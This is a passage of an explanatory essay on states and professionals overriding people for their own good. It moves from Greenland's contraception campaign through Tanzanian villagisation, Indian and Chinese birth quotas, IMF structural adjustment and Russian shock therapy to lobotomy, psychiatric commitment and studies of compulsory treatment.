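Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised in August 2025 and again in person that September in Nuuk, Greenland's capital. In the Nuuk speech, *Mette Frederiksens undskyldningstale til ofrene i spiralsagen* (Frederiksen, 2025), she called the contraception campaign systematic discrimination and said that contraception, a sign of freedom for most women, had become the opposite for some of her listeners. Greenland's prime minister apologised for cases after 1991, when Greenland's own government ran the health service.

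On 27 August 2026 the Danish parliament voted 100 to 10 to pay each affected woman 300,000 kroner, about $47,000. Qarsoq Høegh-Dam, the other Greenlandic member, pointed out that some women had died between the apology and the law. A group of 143 women is also suing the Danish state for 43 million kroner, or about 300,000 each. El Español's *Dinamarca indemnizará a miles de mujeres de Groenlandia* (2026) reports that the case should reach court in 2027.

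## Development plans and economic reforms imposed from above

The Danish officials who wanted smaller families in Greenland saw birth control as part of the island's development. Elsewhere, in the second half of the twentieth century, governments and international lenders tried to reorganise the farms, families and economies of whole countries for the benefit of the people living there. Many of the planners were neither foreign rulers nor dictators, and the poverty they wanted to end was real. The political scientist James Scott tried to explain in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) why so many such plans ended badly.

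### What planners leave out

A government cannot know millions of people and places individually, so it relies on standard names, maps and measures. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott contrasts official names, which a stranger can follow anywhere in the country, with local names, which suit people who already know the place. For example, people in Durham, Connecticut, call one road the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. The state calls it Route 77, which is more useful to an ambulance driver from elsewhere but does not indicate where the road goes.

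The harm begins when planners remake a place to match their simplified description of it. Scott illustrates this with German forestry from the late eighteenth century. State foresters wanted revenue from timber, so their tables recorded the volume of wood and little else. They cleared mixed woodland and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in even rows. The first generation of trees grew well on soil that the old forest had enriched. Yields from the second generation fell, in some places by 20 to 30%, because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, insects and fallen wood that kept the soil fertile.

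Farmers often know such things about their own land without being able to put them in a form that an office could use. Scott borrowed the Greek word *metis* for this kind of practical knowledge. He thought that the worst disasters needed four conditions:

- a state that has simplified nature and society on paper;
- leaders with an exaggerated confidence, which he called *high modernism*, that science equips them to redesign how people live;
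- a government authoritarian enough to impose the design;
- a society too weak to resist it.

The Great Leap Forward met all four conditions. A state that meets only the first can run a census or a pension scheme without doing much harm, and planners have to adapt where people can resist.

In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, DeLong (1999) reads Scott's book as the last stage of the Austrian school of economics' long struggle against central planning. Friedrich Hayek, a leading member of that school, argued in 1945 that no planner can collect the knowledge of local circumstances scattered among millions of people, and that market prices put it to use without anyone collecting it. Scott did not share Hayek's enthusiasm for markets, because he thought large companies also impose uniformity. If he was right, market reforms that distant experts design from a standard list can fail in the same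 way as collective farms.

Scott chose his cases because they were disasters, so they show how simplified plans fail but not how often. Some simplified plans have succeeded, including vaccination programmes that use one schedule for millions of children and some states' plans for rapid industrial growth.

### Tanzanian villagisation

Julius Nyerere led Tanzania from independence until 1985. Most farmers there lived in scattered homesteads, and he argued that the state could bring them schools, clinics and clean water only if they lived closer together. He also wanted them to farm together, and he called the policy *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood" in Swahili. In *Socialism and Rural Development* (1967) he wrote that such communities could work only with willing members, and that the government's task was to explain and encourage.

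Some peasants in the southern region of Ruvuma had already set up communal villages of their own accord. Their association linked more than a dozen villages, which ran a school and decided for themselves how to share work and income. Party officials resented the association's independence, and the ruling party disbanded it in 1969.

By 1973 only about 15% of the population lived in ujamaa villages. That November Nyerere announced that living in a village was now compulsory, and the party gave itself until the end of 1976 to move everyone. According to Scott, Nyerere had concluded that the government could not force people to be socialists but could make sure that they lived in villages.

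Officials, soldiers and party militia told families to move, often at short notice, and in some places burned or pulled down their houses to stop them returning. Planners preferred to put the new villages beside roads, with the houses in straight lines, which was convenient for lorries and inspectors. Many families then had to walk a long way to their fields or farm unfamiliar soil. Local officials reported how many people they had moved, but this was not evidence of whether anyone was better off, and neither was the hunting that officials observed in the High Arctic.

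By 1977 the government claimed that about 13 million people lived in more than 7,000 villages. Many of them had not moved, because officials had registered the place where they already lived as a village. Scott puts the number relocated at 5 million or more. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 80% of the rural population was living in planned villages within a few years.

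Food production fell during the main years of resettlement, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain. Scott reports Nyerere's remark that the money spent on those imports would have bought every family a cow. But Carlitz and colleagues note in the appendix to their study that severe droughts struck between 1974 and 1976, during the moves, so the shortfall cannot be blamed on resettlement alone. The longer record is stronger evidence against resettlement. Gerlach, in *Tanzania*, names soil exhaustion and stagnant yields among the consequences of villagisation, and drought cannot explain yields that stay flat after the rain returns. Scott's account would lead us to expect exhausted soil when families who used to spread out and rest their land all farm the same ground.

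#### What the villages left behind

In *Essays in Economic History and Development* (2013), the economist Philip Osafo-Kwaako compared districts within the same region that had more or fewer planned villages. He found that more villagisation brought more schooling in the short run, including higher rates of literacy and primary school completion. Today the heavily villagised districts have more of some public goods, and their people report taking part in community activities more often. But they also see officials as more corrupt, and household consumption per head is significantly lower. He suggests the villages' economies failed to diversify.

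Officials may have moved more people in districts that were already different, so Osafo-Kwaako checked his results using each district's ethnic mix and whether it had a drought in the 1970s, much as Lowes and Montero used soil in Central Africa. Drought is a doubtful choice because districts prone to it may be poor for that reason alone. Even so, Silwal (2023), in *Three essays on agriculture and economic development in Tanzania*, also treats villagisation as the "adverse legacy of a failed historical policy".

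The villages also strengthened national identity, as Nyerere wanted. Their schools taught a new curriculum meant to make children think of themselves as Tanzanians. Carlitz and colleagues compared people who had been of primary school age during the policy with people slightly too old or too young, in districts with more and less villagisation. Where villagisation was one standard deviation more intense (a measure of how much districts differ), the exposed group identified with the nation rather than their ethnic group by 0.23 standard deviations more. Men in that group were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to marry a woman from another ethnic group. General trust in other ethnic groups did not rise.

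The same group was more willing to respect the state's authority and to approve of one-party rule, and demanded less accountability from the government. Osafo-Kwaako's earlier work, however, found that people in heavily villagised districts rejected one-party rule more. Both findings can be true, because he compared whole districts while the later study compared age groups. Adults may have grown more critical after officials moved them, while their children learned loyalty at school. The children's approval is induced endorsement, so it tells us little about whether the policy was good for them.

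On the own-aims test, villagisation succeeded in schooling and national feeling but failed in farming. A fair alternative for the comparison test would have been for the state to build schools and clinics in central places and let people decide whether to move closer. Nobody tried this on a large scale, although the people of Ruvuma had shown that some peasants would choose village life.

### Birth quotas in India and China

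States that set targets for grain or villages also set targets for births. They usually justified lower birth rates as good for both the family and the nation, so these are only partly cases of overriding people for their own good.

In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, pushed a campaign to sterilise men with two or more children. Officials and schoolteachers had to bring in a set number of people or lose pay. Some state governments withheld ration cards, licences or housing from men who could not produce a sterilisation certificate. Doctors carried out about 8 million sterilisations in the year to March 1977, around three times as many as the year before. A later judicial inquiry, the Shah Commission, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

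Indira Gandhi then called an election, apparently expecting to win. Her party lost every seat in Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Punjab, Haryana and Delhi, northern areas where the campaign had been harsh, and did much better in the south. People were also voting against censorship and arrests, so the result didn't reflect opposition to sterilisation alone. Still, few governments that overrode people for their own good have faced those people's votes so soon afterwards. Sterilisations fell below a million the next year.

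China's one-child policy lasted from 1980 to 2015. Whyte, in *Modifying China's One-Child Policy*, explains that the limit was mandatory almost only in cities, and that over 90% of births in the largest cities were only children. Many rural couples could have a second child, particularly if the first was a girl. Officials enforced the limits with fines, sterilisations and abortions, some of them forced. In 1983 alone, they recorded more than 20 million sterilisations.

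The Chinese government says that its birth control programme prevented 400 million births. Its family planning commission reached the figure by extending the trend of 1950 to 1970 into later decades, which gave a birth rate of 28.4 per thousand people in 1998, when the actual rate was 15.6. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, reject this claim. Most of the fall in fertility came before the one-child policy began, as the average number of children per woman went from nearly six in 1970 to under three by the end of the decade. The 1970s campaign for later marriage and fewer children was itself partly coercive. Whyte and colleagues also argue that the official method ignores economic development, the main cause of falling birth rates worldwide, and that China's boom after 1978 would have lowered the birth rate anyway.

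Other demographers still defend a figure of that size. A projection based on Vietnam, which had its own two-child programme, implies that all of China's programmes since the early 1970s had reduced its population by about 360 million by 2015. A projection based on 16 other countries gives about 520 million. Neither comparison is very close, because no other country grew as China did.

The dispute matters for the own-aims test because the policy achieved little if births would have fallen anyway. On the comparison test, a large number of prevented births does not clearly count in the policy's favor, because the more births it prevented by compulsion, the more parents' wishes it overrode. Anyone who counts those missing births as a benefit has to show that the couples concerned, or other people, were better off as a result.

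### Loans with conditions

Around 1980 many poor countries could no longer repay their foreign debts. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank offered them loans if they carried out "structural adjustment". This usually meant reducing budget deficits and food subsidies, devaluing the currency, admitting more imports and selling state companies. In 1989 the economist John Williamson listed ten such policies under the name "Washington Consensus".

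Staff from the IMF and the World Bank negotiated the terms with a country's finance ministry and central bank. The government then signed a letter presenting the programme as its own. The boards that approved the loans gave countries votes largely in proportion to their financial contributions, so rich countries held most of the votes. The Center for Economic and Policy Research's *A Survey of the Impacts of IMF Structural Adjustment in Africa* records the complaint that the IMF was in effect dictating economic policy to poor countries.

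The lenders enforced the terms by paying in instalments, which they could withhold. Other creditors seldom rescheduled a country's debts unless it had an agreement with the IMF, so a government that refused the terms stood to lose far more than one loan. Zambia broke off its programme in 1987, after riots over the price of maize meal, but was negotiating with the IMF again within about two years.

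Structural adjustment is a mixed case because lenders wanted their money back as well as growth. It is also less clear whom it overrode than it was in Tanzania. BBN Times distinguishes the complaint that Washington was telling countries what to do from the complaint that its advice did not work, which critics often combine. Governments signed the agreements under pressure, and their voters had often not agreed to them. In 1985 Nigeria's military government held a public debate on whether to take an IMF loan, and opinion was strongly against it. The government declined the loan, but the next year it adopted much the same policies as the loan would have required.

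Some elected leaders did the same. Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 by opposing his rival's plan for a sudden rise in prices, then imposed such a rise himself less than two weeks after taking office. The political scientist Susan Stokes studied such reversals across Latin America in *Mandates and Democracy* (2001). She argued that some of these presidents sincerely thought voters were mistaken about what would help them and would come round once the economy recovered, which is the same wager on later approval that Dworkin described.

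Fujimori won re-election in 1995 with about 64% of the vote. Peruvians had reasons to be grateful, since inflation had collapsed and his government had captured the leader of a brutal insurgency. But he had also closed the congress in 1992, so the vote was not a clean test of public approval. In Argentina, Carlos Menem also abandoned his campaign platform and won again in 1995, but the economy collapsed in 2001 and 2002. Approval six years after a reform can come too early to be good evidence that the reform succeeded.

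#### Why economists disagree about the results

The economist William Easterly, who had worked at the World Bank, found in *What did structural adjustment adjust?* (2005) that none of the 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans from 1980 to 1999 both grew at a reasonable rate and controlled all the main policy distortions, such as high inflation. About half of all borrowers had severe distortions, regardless of how many loans they had received. In the working paper behind the article, he counted 30 adjustment loans to Argentina and 26 each to Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana.

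Countries in trouble receive more loans, so poor growth among frequent borrowers doesn't prove that the loans did harm. In the 2002 text of his working paper, Easterly reported that none of his methods could detect a positive or negative effect of adjustment lending on growth, and warned that adjustment lending differs from adjustment policies. In a later post for NYU DRI, *Wow did somebody actually read one of my obscure academic articles?*, he wrote that economic policies had improved in many countries, but that the improvement bore no relation to how much adjustment lending they had received. He said the lenders had got "the worst of both worlds", because they were blamed for forcing reforms on countries without having much influence over them.

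Outcomes for poverty, inequality, health and education look worse. *The Effect of IMF and World Bank Programmes on Poverty* (Easterly, 2001) found that the poor gained less from economic growth in countries with many adjustment loans. According to *The Washington Counterfactual* (Developing Economics, 2021), indebted countries that adopted the reforms in the 1980s and 1990s tended to have more poverty and worse health and education. *How structural adjustment programs affect inequality* (Forster, Kentikelenis and colleagues, 2019) examined the specific conditions in IMF programmes in up to 135 countries between 1980 and 2014. It found that the conditions increased income inequality, particularly those on government spending, trade and finance, external debt and interest rates.

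Opinion then shifted among some economists, including Easterly. In *In Search of Reforms for Growth* (2019), Easterly wrote that the earlier verdict rested on years when Africa and Latin America hardly grew. He concluded, in slides quoted by *Updating towards the effectiveness of economic policy*, that countries reformed much more between 1999 and 2015 than between 1980 and 1998, and that better policies were associated with better growth, though he did not claim that the policies caused it. The Brookings Institution's *Washington Consensus reforms and economic performance in sub-Saharan Africa* reports a similar pattern in Africa, where reforming countries did worse in the 1980s and 1990s and considerably better over the following two decades.

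Grier and Grier (2021), in *The Washington consensus works*, do make a causal claim. They looked for large, lasting jumps in an index of economic freedom whose parts match the old consensus fairly closely, and found 49 in 141 countries from 1970 to 2015. Marginal Revolution's *The Washington Consensus Works* (2020) quotes their main result, that countries with sustained reform were 16% richer ten years later. That is about 1.5% of extra growth a year. Callais and Young (2023) applied the method to different income groups, and the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, quotes the Griers' summary that all ten income deciles gained.

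Three differences account for much of the disagreement.

A study that stops in 1999 covers the debt crisis and the pain of adjustment, and not the recovery. But the recovery coincided with rising commodity prices and large-scale debt relief, which would have helped poor countries whatever policies they followed.

The favourable studies mostly measure average income. Inequality, health and schooling can worsen while income rises, as Forster and colleagues' findings on inequality suggest. Callais and Young's findings on inequality suggest the opposite, but they studied reforms that lasted, not IMF conditions.

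Easterly's 2005 paper measures reform by loans, while the Griers measure it by policies that governments kept. The Griers' choice tends to raise the gain they find, because governments are more likely to keep reforms that are working. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 countries free their economies. Ten gain 4% a year and keep the reforms, and ten gain nothing and reverse them. A study of lasting reforms would find a gain of 4% a year, but a government deciding whether to start could expect only 2% on average.

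The evidence suggests that open, stable economic policies probably help growth in countries that persist with them, but that making loans conditional on these policies was a poor way to get countries to adopt them. Later growth also does not justify making people give up food subsidies in the 1980s, because the older people among them, like the Soviet peasants of the 1930s, had little chance of benefiting from it.

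### Shock therapy in Russia

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, its shops were nearly empty. Russia's new government, under President Boris Yeltsin, chose to free most prices at once in January 1992 and then quickly transfer state companies to private owners, an approach known as "shock therapy". Yeltsin had told Russians that life would get harder for about half a year and then improve. Prices rose about 25-fold during 1992, and output kept falling for most of the decade. The policy failed badly by its own aims, at least on the promised timetable.

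It is less obvious whether shock therapy overrode anyone's wishes. Russians had elected Yeltsin in June 1991, and that autumn the parliament gave him special powers to reform the economy by decree. On 25 April 1993, after more than a year of soaring prices, the government asked voters whether they approved of its economic and social policy since 1992. About 53% of those who voted said yes, on a turnout of about 64%. So it seems wrong to say that the Russian people had rejected the first 15 months of shock therapy. People in Tanzania and Greenland were never asked such a question about the policies imposed on them.

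The vote is weaker evidence of public support for what came after. Voucher auctions of state companies had only just started, so voters could not yet judge them. In September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved the parliament, which had turned against his reforms, and in October he had the army shell its building. That December the main reform party won only about 15% of the party vote, behind a nationalist party with 23%. In 1995, without consulting voters, the government let a few bankers acquire some of the country's most valuable companies cheaply in return for loans. The later stages of privatisation therefore look more like an override than the first stage does, although the government's motives by then included winning the next election.

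Later surveys found little gratitude for privatisation. *Everyone Hates Privatization, but Why?* (Denisova, Eller, Frye and Zhuravskaya, 2012) used a 2006 survey of 28,000 people in 28 post-communist countries. Most wanted the government to revise privatisation in some way, but most also preferred to keep the companies in private hands. People evidently objected more to how the new owners had acquired the companies than to private ownership.

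#### Did privatisation kill people?

Deaths in Russia rose by about 40% between 1990 and 1994, mostly among men of working age. King and Stuckler's *Mass Privatization and the Post-communist Mortality Crisis* (2007) describes a "mortality belt" from Estonia to Ukraine, where life expectancy fell by up to six years. Heart disease, alcohol poisoning, murder and suicide accounted for much of the rise in deaths.

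In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) blamed one of the reforms, mass privatisation, for a rise in deaths among working-age men. They defined it as transferring at least a quarter of large state companies to private owners within two years, and compared its timing with these men's death rates in 25 post-communist countries. Mass privatisation was associated with a rise of about 13% in those rates. They suggested that because Soviet-era employers had provided health and social care, workers who lost their jobs also lost that care (Medical Xpress, 2009). The association was no longer statistically significant where more than 45% of people belonged to at least one social organisation, such as a church or trade union, according to the summary quoted in Histologion's *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009).

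The economist John Earle objected the same year in *Mass Privatisation and Mortality*, a letter to the journal that had published the study. He and Scott Gehlbach then reworked the analysis in *Did Post-Communist Privatization Increase Mortality?* (2011). They found that the link weakened or disappeared when they made any of three changes:

- recalculating which countries had undergone mass privatisation, and when;
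- allowing a short delay before a policy could affect death rates;
- allowing each country its own underlying trend in mortality.

The last change matters most for Russia, where deaths had been rising since the late 1980s, before privatisation began. Earle and Gehlbach also compared regions within Russia and found no evidence that those that privatised more had more deaths in the early 1990s. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski, in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*, reanalysed the original data and also disputed the finding.

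The suggested mechanism, job loss, is also in doubt. CEPR's *Mass privatisation and mortality* cites company-level research by Brown, Earle and Telegdy, who found that privatisation in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine had not generally led to the large job losses that workers feared. However, privatisation may have harmed health even without job losses, since a company could keep its workers but close its clinic.

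Two later studies support different explanations for the deaths. Azarova and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns in post-Soviet Russia*, found that working-age men in towns dependent on a single employer were about 13% more likely to die where privatisation was fast than where it was slow. Stuckler, King and McKee were among the researchers, so this is not an independent check, but it avoids comparing whole countries with different histories. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, attribute a large share of the deaths to drink. Gorbachev sharply restricted alcohol from 1985, and deaths fell. The campaign collapsed after about three years, and deaths then rose most in the regions where it had saved the most lives. Some of the men who died in the early 1990s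 would therefore have died in the late 1980s without the unpopular restrictions.

These findings are compatible. Fast privatisation may have killed men in company towns and still explain only a minority of the national rise in mortality, since even a 13% increase is much smaller than Russia's.

#### Poland

Poland offers a useful comparison because it freed prices just as abruptly but was slower to privatise its large companies.

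| | Poland | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Government frees most prices | January 1990 | January 1992 |
| Mass privatisation | From 1995, on a small scale | 1992–94, covering most of industry |
| Output | Fell by more than 15% in two years, above its 1989 level by about 1996 | Fell by about 40% by 1998, back to its 1990 level by about 2007 |
| Men's life expectancy | About 66 in 1990, nearly 68 in 1995 | About 64 in 1990, under 58 in 1994 |

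Abrupt price reform does not have to kill people on a large scale. The speed of privatisation alone does not explain why Russia fared worse than Poland, because the Czech Republic also gave away state companies through vouchers and had no such surge in deaths. Poland also differed from Russia in having a large private farming sector, functioning courts, less lethal drinking and creditors who forgave about half its official debt. Comparing only two countries cannot separate these causes.

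Poles did not vote for shock therapy in advance. In June 1989 they voted overwhelmingly for Solidarity, the anti-communist trade union movement, which had promised in its programme to protect workers from price rises. In 1993 they voted in a government led by former communists, which slowed the reforms but kept most of them. Voters could punish the reformers without undoing the policy, and a government that knows it can lose office has a reason to soften the most painful parts.

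### Bad policies and bad ways of imposing them

A policy can fail because it was a poor idea that would have gone wrong even among people who chose it. It can also fail because someone forced it on people, when it would have worked if they had been free to choose it, change it or leave.

Communal farming in Tanzania failed because the idea itself was flawed. Even in the early, voluntary villages, most families put more effort into their own plots than into the shared land. The poor choice of village sites, however, resulted from coercion. Few farmers would have chosen to live far from their fields to be near a road, but officials could move them without asking.

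Amartya Sen's *Development as Freedom* (1999) compares China during the first decade of the one-child policy with the Indian state of Kerala, which educated girls and offered contraception without limiting how many children couples could have. Between 1979 and 1991, the average number of children per woman fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala. Kerala achieved smaller families without the forced operations and fear that compulsion brought to China. However, Kerala had unusually high female literacy for a poor state, and China might not have matched it quickly.

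The most direct evidence on structural adjustment comes from the World Bank's own loans. In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), David Dollar and Jakob Svensson analysed 272 of them. They found that success depended mostly on politics in the borrowing country, and that elected governments did better. Once they allowed for this, the time and money the Bank spent preparing and supervising a loan made no difference, and neither did the number of conditions it attached. They measured whether governments carried out the reforms, not whether people gained from them. But their results fit Easterly's finding that lending had little influence on policy, and suggest that conditions mostly failed to make unwilling governments reform.

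Such comparisons make the voluntary version look better than it is, because people tend to choose policies that suit their circumstances. A village that volunteers for a project probably has better land for it than one that refuses. Experiments that assign participation at random can avoid this bias, but nobody can assign a national economic policy that way.

The distinction also fails in practice, because the power to compel affects what planners propose. Nyerere's early scheme had to offer people something they wanted in order to attract them. Once his officials could use soldiers to move people, badly sited villages filled up as quickly as good ones, and the officials had no reason to find out which were which.

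## Psychiatric treatment without consent

Nyerere's officials moved whole villages without examining anyone's circumstances, whereas psychiatrists decide about one person at a time. Psychiatrists also have a better reason than most people who override others to discount what the person says, because some mental illnesses impair judgment. But the law often lets them treat people without consent even when those people can still make their own decisions. Researchers have compared similar people whom the authorities did and did not override, which nobody could do for Tanzania.

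### Lobotomy

In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began directing operations on asylum patients in Lisbon to destroy nerve fibres behind the forehead. He believed that fixed ideas depended on overly rigid connections between brain cells. The next year he reported that, of his first 20 patients, seven had recovered, seven had improved and six were unchanged. He had followed them for only weeks, had no comparison group, and judged the results himself. José Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who had supplied the first patients, thought the operation had damaged their personalities and refused to send more. Moniz won a Nobel Prize for the operation in 1949.

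The American neurologist Walter Freeman took up the operation in 1936 with the surgeon James Watts and named it lobotomy. By Freeman's account, their first patient, Alice Hammatt, tried to back out when she learnt that they would shave her head. He promised to spare her curls, had them shaved off anyway, and noted afterwards that she no longer cared. An operation that dulls people's concern about what happens to them will produce few complaints, so their contentment afterwards is a clear case of induced endorsement.

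In 1946 Freeman began reaching the brain through the eye socket with an instrument like an ice pick, often after knocking the patient out with electric shocks. The procedure took minutes and didn't require a surgeon. Watts objected, and the partnership broke up. Freeman toured state hospitals demonstrating the method, and in West Virginia in 1952 he operated on 228 patients in about two weeks.

American state mental hospitals had reasons to welcome Freeman. By 1950 they held about half a million people, many more than they had room for, and they had no effective drug for psychosis. Staff counted a patient as improved if she went home or became quieter, even if she had also lost her initiative. Freeman called the result "surgically induced childhood".

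Tooth and Newton's official survey of 10,365 lobotomies in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954 classed 41% of patients as recovered or greatly improved, 28% as slightly improved, 25% as unchanged and 2% as worse. The other 4% had died. But the ratings were mostly the hospitals' own, and some patients, particularly those with depression, would have recovered without surgery. American doctors performed perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 lobotomies. At the same death rate, 1,600 to 2,000 of those patients would have died, though nobody kept a full count.

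Relatives usually consented to lobotomies on the patient's behalf. In 1960 Walter Freeman lobotomized Howard Dully, a 12-year-old whose stepmother found him defiant. Freeman noted, among other things, that the boy daydreamed and objected to going to bed.

The Soviet Union banned lobotomy in 1950 as contrary to the principles of humanity. In the United States, lobotomy began to decline when chlorpromazine, the first effective antipsychotic drug, reached hospitals in 1954. Most doctors seem to have stopped because they now had an easier way to calm patients, not because anyone had convinced them that the earlier results were wrong. Freeman carried on until 1967, when a patient he was operating on for the third time died of a brain haemorrhage.

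### Emptying the hospitals

The population of American state mental hospitals peaked at about 559,000 in 1955. At the time, most states allowed a court to commit anyone who was mentally ill and in need of treatment, a standard that left the decision largely to doctors.

Two court cases in the 1970s limited the power of American states to confine psychiatric patients. In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court in Wisconsin ruled for Alberta Lessard, a schoolteacher whom police had taken to a mental health centre. The court required the state to show an extreme likelihood that she would do immediate harm to herself or others, and gave her the right to a lawyer and a proper hearing. *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) concerned Kenneth Donaldson, whom a Florida hospital had held for almost 15 years with very little treatment. Nobody had shown that he was dangerous, and a friend and a halfway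 house had offered to take him in, but the superintendent refused to let him go. The Supreme Court held that a state cannot simply confine a person who is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with help.

The new dangerousness standard changed the justification for commitment as well as the number of people it covered. Confining someone because they may hurt others is not paternalism, so commitment since the 1970s has been only partly paternalistic. Confining someone as a "danger to self" is still paternalistic, but the standard tied it to a prediction that somebody could later check.

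By 1980 the hospitals held about 130,000 people. Court rulings were only one cause of the decline, which had started well before them. The new drugs also contributed, as did federal funding rules. From 1965 the federal government would help pay for poor patients in nursing homes, but not for most adults under 65 in mental hospitals. Congress had voted in 1963 to fund community mental health centres, but fewer than half of the roughly 1,500 that planners expected opened.

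After long-stay psychiatric hospitals closed, many former patients ended up in squalid boarding houses, on the streets or in jail. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) cites two studies of the closures. Raphael and Stoll found that those of the 1950s and 1960s did not move people with serious mental illness into prisons, but that those of the 1970s and 1980s accounted for 4 to 7% of the growth in incarceration over the next two decades. Davis and colleagues suggested that the closures hurt the most seriously ill but helped people with milder problems who could get treatment nearby.

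So ending an override can fail too, and here it failed partly because governments acted on only half of what patients wanted. Donaldson wanted to leave, but he also had somewhere to go. The Italian city of Trieste closed its asylum in the 1970s and replaced it with neighbourhood centres. In *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, Welle, a researcher on *A Danger to Self and Others*, told Aftab that Trieste now commits about 8 people per 100,000 a year, compared with an estimated 357 in the United States.

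American policy has been moving back towards compulsion. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to expand the commitment of homeless people with serious mental illness or addiction. National Law Review's *Executive Order 14321 at One Year* (2026) explains that the executive order works through federal grants, because state law still decides who can be committed. It adds that several states have made commitment easier without paying for enough extra beds. In Massachusetts, people waiting for a place may be held in jails and prisons without any criminal charge, according to a campaign group's research reported in Davis Vanguard's *Forced Hospitalization Expands Carceral Control Over Mental Illness, Substance Use, Report Warns* (2026).

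New York has loosened the requirement that people be dangerous before they are admitted without consent. *Policy Analysis of Involuntary Psychiatric Hospital Admission* describes a proposal by Eric Adams, then the city's mayor, to admit people who cannot meet their basic needs even if they have done no recent harm. The state wrote a similar standard into law in 2025. It is easier to observe that someone lives on the street than to predict a suicide, but the new standard is closer to the old one, which was based on need for treatment.

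### A randomised trial of compulsion at home

Many governments also compel people to accept treatment after they leave hospital. England and Wales introduced community treatment orders in 2008. Patients under these orders must keep to conditions, such as attending appointments, and doctors can recall them to hospital. The orders were meant to prevent the cycle in which patients go home, stop their medication and relapse.

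Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues tested this in the OCTET trial (2013), which recruited 336 people with psychosis who were about to leave hospital after compulsory treatment. The researchers could lawfully assign patients at random to a community treatment order or a short period of supervised leave, because both were legal and in ordinary use for releasing detained patients. The typical patient on an order then spent 183 days under compulsion in the community, against 8 days for the typical patient on leave.

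Within a year, 59 of the 166 patients on orders and 60 of the 167 on leave had been readmitted to hospital, or 36% of each group. The orders did not delay readmission or significantly shorten the time patients spent in hospital, and the groups had similar symptoms and social lives. The researchers concluded that their findings did not justify so large a loss of liberty. When they followed up after three years, the results were much the same.

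The trial could have missed a modest effect. Its margin of error ranged from orders cutting readmissions by a quarter to raising them by a third, or from a base of 36% to anywhere between about 27% and 48%. Some patients did not get their randomly assigned arrangement. Others never entered the trial because they declined or their doctors would not leave the choice to chance, and these may include the patients whom orders would have helped most. Both trial groups also had fairly good community care. Still, a 2017 Cochrane review that pooled OCTET with two American trials found no clear difference in hospital use, social functioning or quality of life, although people under orders were less likely to become victims of crime.

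The OCTET trial is about the best evidence available on overriding people for their own good, but it has had a limited effect on policy. The Mental Health Act 2025, which covers England and Wales, keeps community treatment orders but tightens the conditions for them. It also raises the threshold for detention to a risk of serious harm, requires a reasonable prospect that treatment will benefit the patient, and ends long-term civil detention for autism or learning disability alone. The government expects to take up to ten years to bring all of it into force.

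Forty-eight US states have a version of these orders. Carolina Journal's *Report calls for reform to involuntary commitment, mental health treatment* describes an April 2026 report by a North Carolina legislative committee, set up after several killings by people with severe mental illness. The committee wants more of the orders, citing evidence from other states that they reduce repeat admissions. New York published an evaluation of its programme in July 2026. According to Truthout's *Forced Psychiatric Care Can Feel Like a “Forever Sentence,” Victims Say*, the evaluation found that court orders had no benefit beyond that of voluntary access to housing and care, and some of its researchers accuse the state's mental health office of overstating the benefits. The office replied that its conclusions were quantitative and verifiable. The dispute seems to be about what to compare the orders with.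 Patients under orders spend less time in hospital than before, but the evaluators say the same services would have achieved this without a court order.

### Judgment calls in Allegheny County

The effects of forced admission itself are much harder to determine. Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026) reports that nearly a third of people treated for a first episode enter treatment involuntarily, and that five years later they are functioning less well than those who entered voluntarily. Force may have harmed them, or doctors may have used it on the people who were already most ill.

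Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy got around this problem in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When a relative, doctor or police officer reports that someone is dangerous because of mental illness, police can take the person to an emergency department. A physician there must examine the person within two hours and either order a stay of up to five days or let them go, usually with a referral to voluntary care. A court can extend the stay. Whichever physician is free takes the most urgent case waiting, so chance largely determines which physician on the shift a patient sees.

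It matters which physician a person happens to get, because physicians disagree about whom to hospitalise. Those near the lenient end of the range hospitalised 64% of the people they examined, and those near the strict end hospitalised 93%. Of the 424 physicians in the study, 46 hospitalised everyone. One doctor told Welle that he was "rarely" certain of his decision when he finished an examination.

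The method works as follows, with invented figures. Strict physicians hospitalise 900 of 1,000 patients, and lenient ones hospitalise 600 of another 1,000. Since luck divided the patients, the two groups should be equally ill. If 50 of the first group and 41 of the second later face violent-crime charges, the only known reason for the extra 9 is the extra 300 hospitalisations:

9 ÷ 300 = 3%

Hospitalisation therefore raised the risk by three percentage points among the 300 patients in each group whose treatment depended on which physician they saw. The comparison does not measure its effect on the other 700 in each group, because both kinds of physician would have treated them the same way.

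The real study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults aged 18 to 64 between June 2014 and the end of 2023, of which 78% ended in hospitalisation. About 43% were judgment-call cases, which some physicians would have hospitalised and others would not. Within three months of the evaluation, these were the risks for that group:

| Outcome for judgment-call patients | If released | If hospitalised |
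|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

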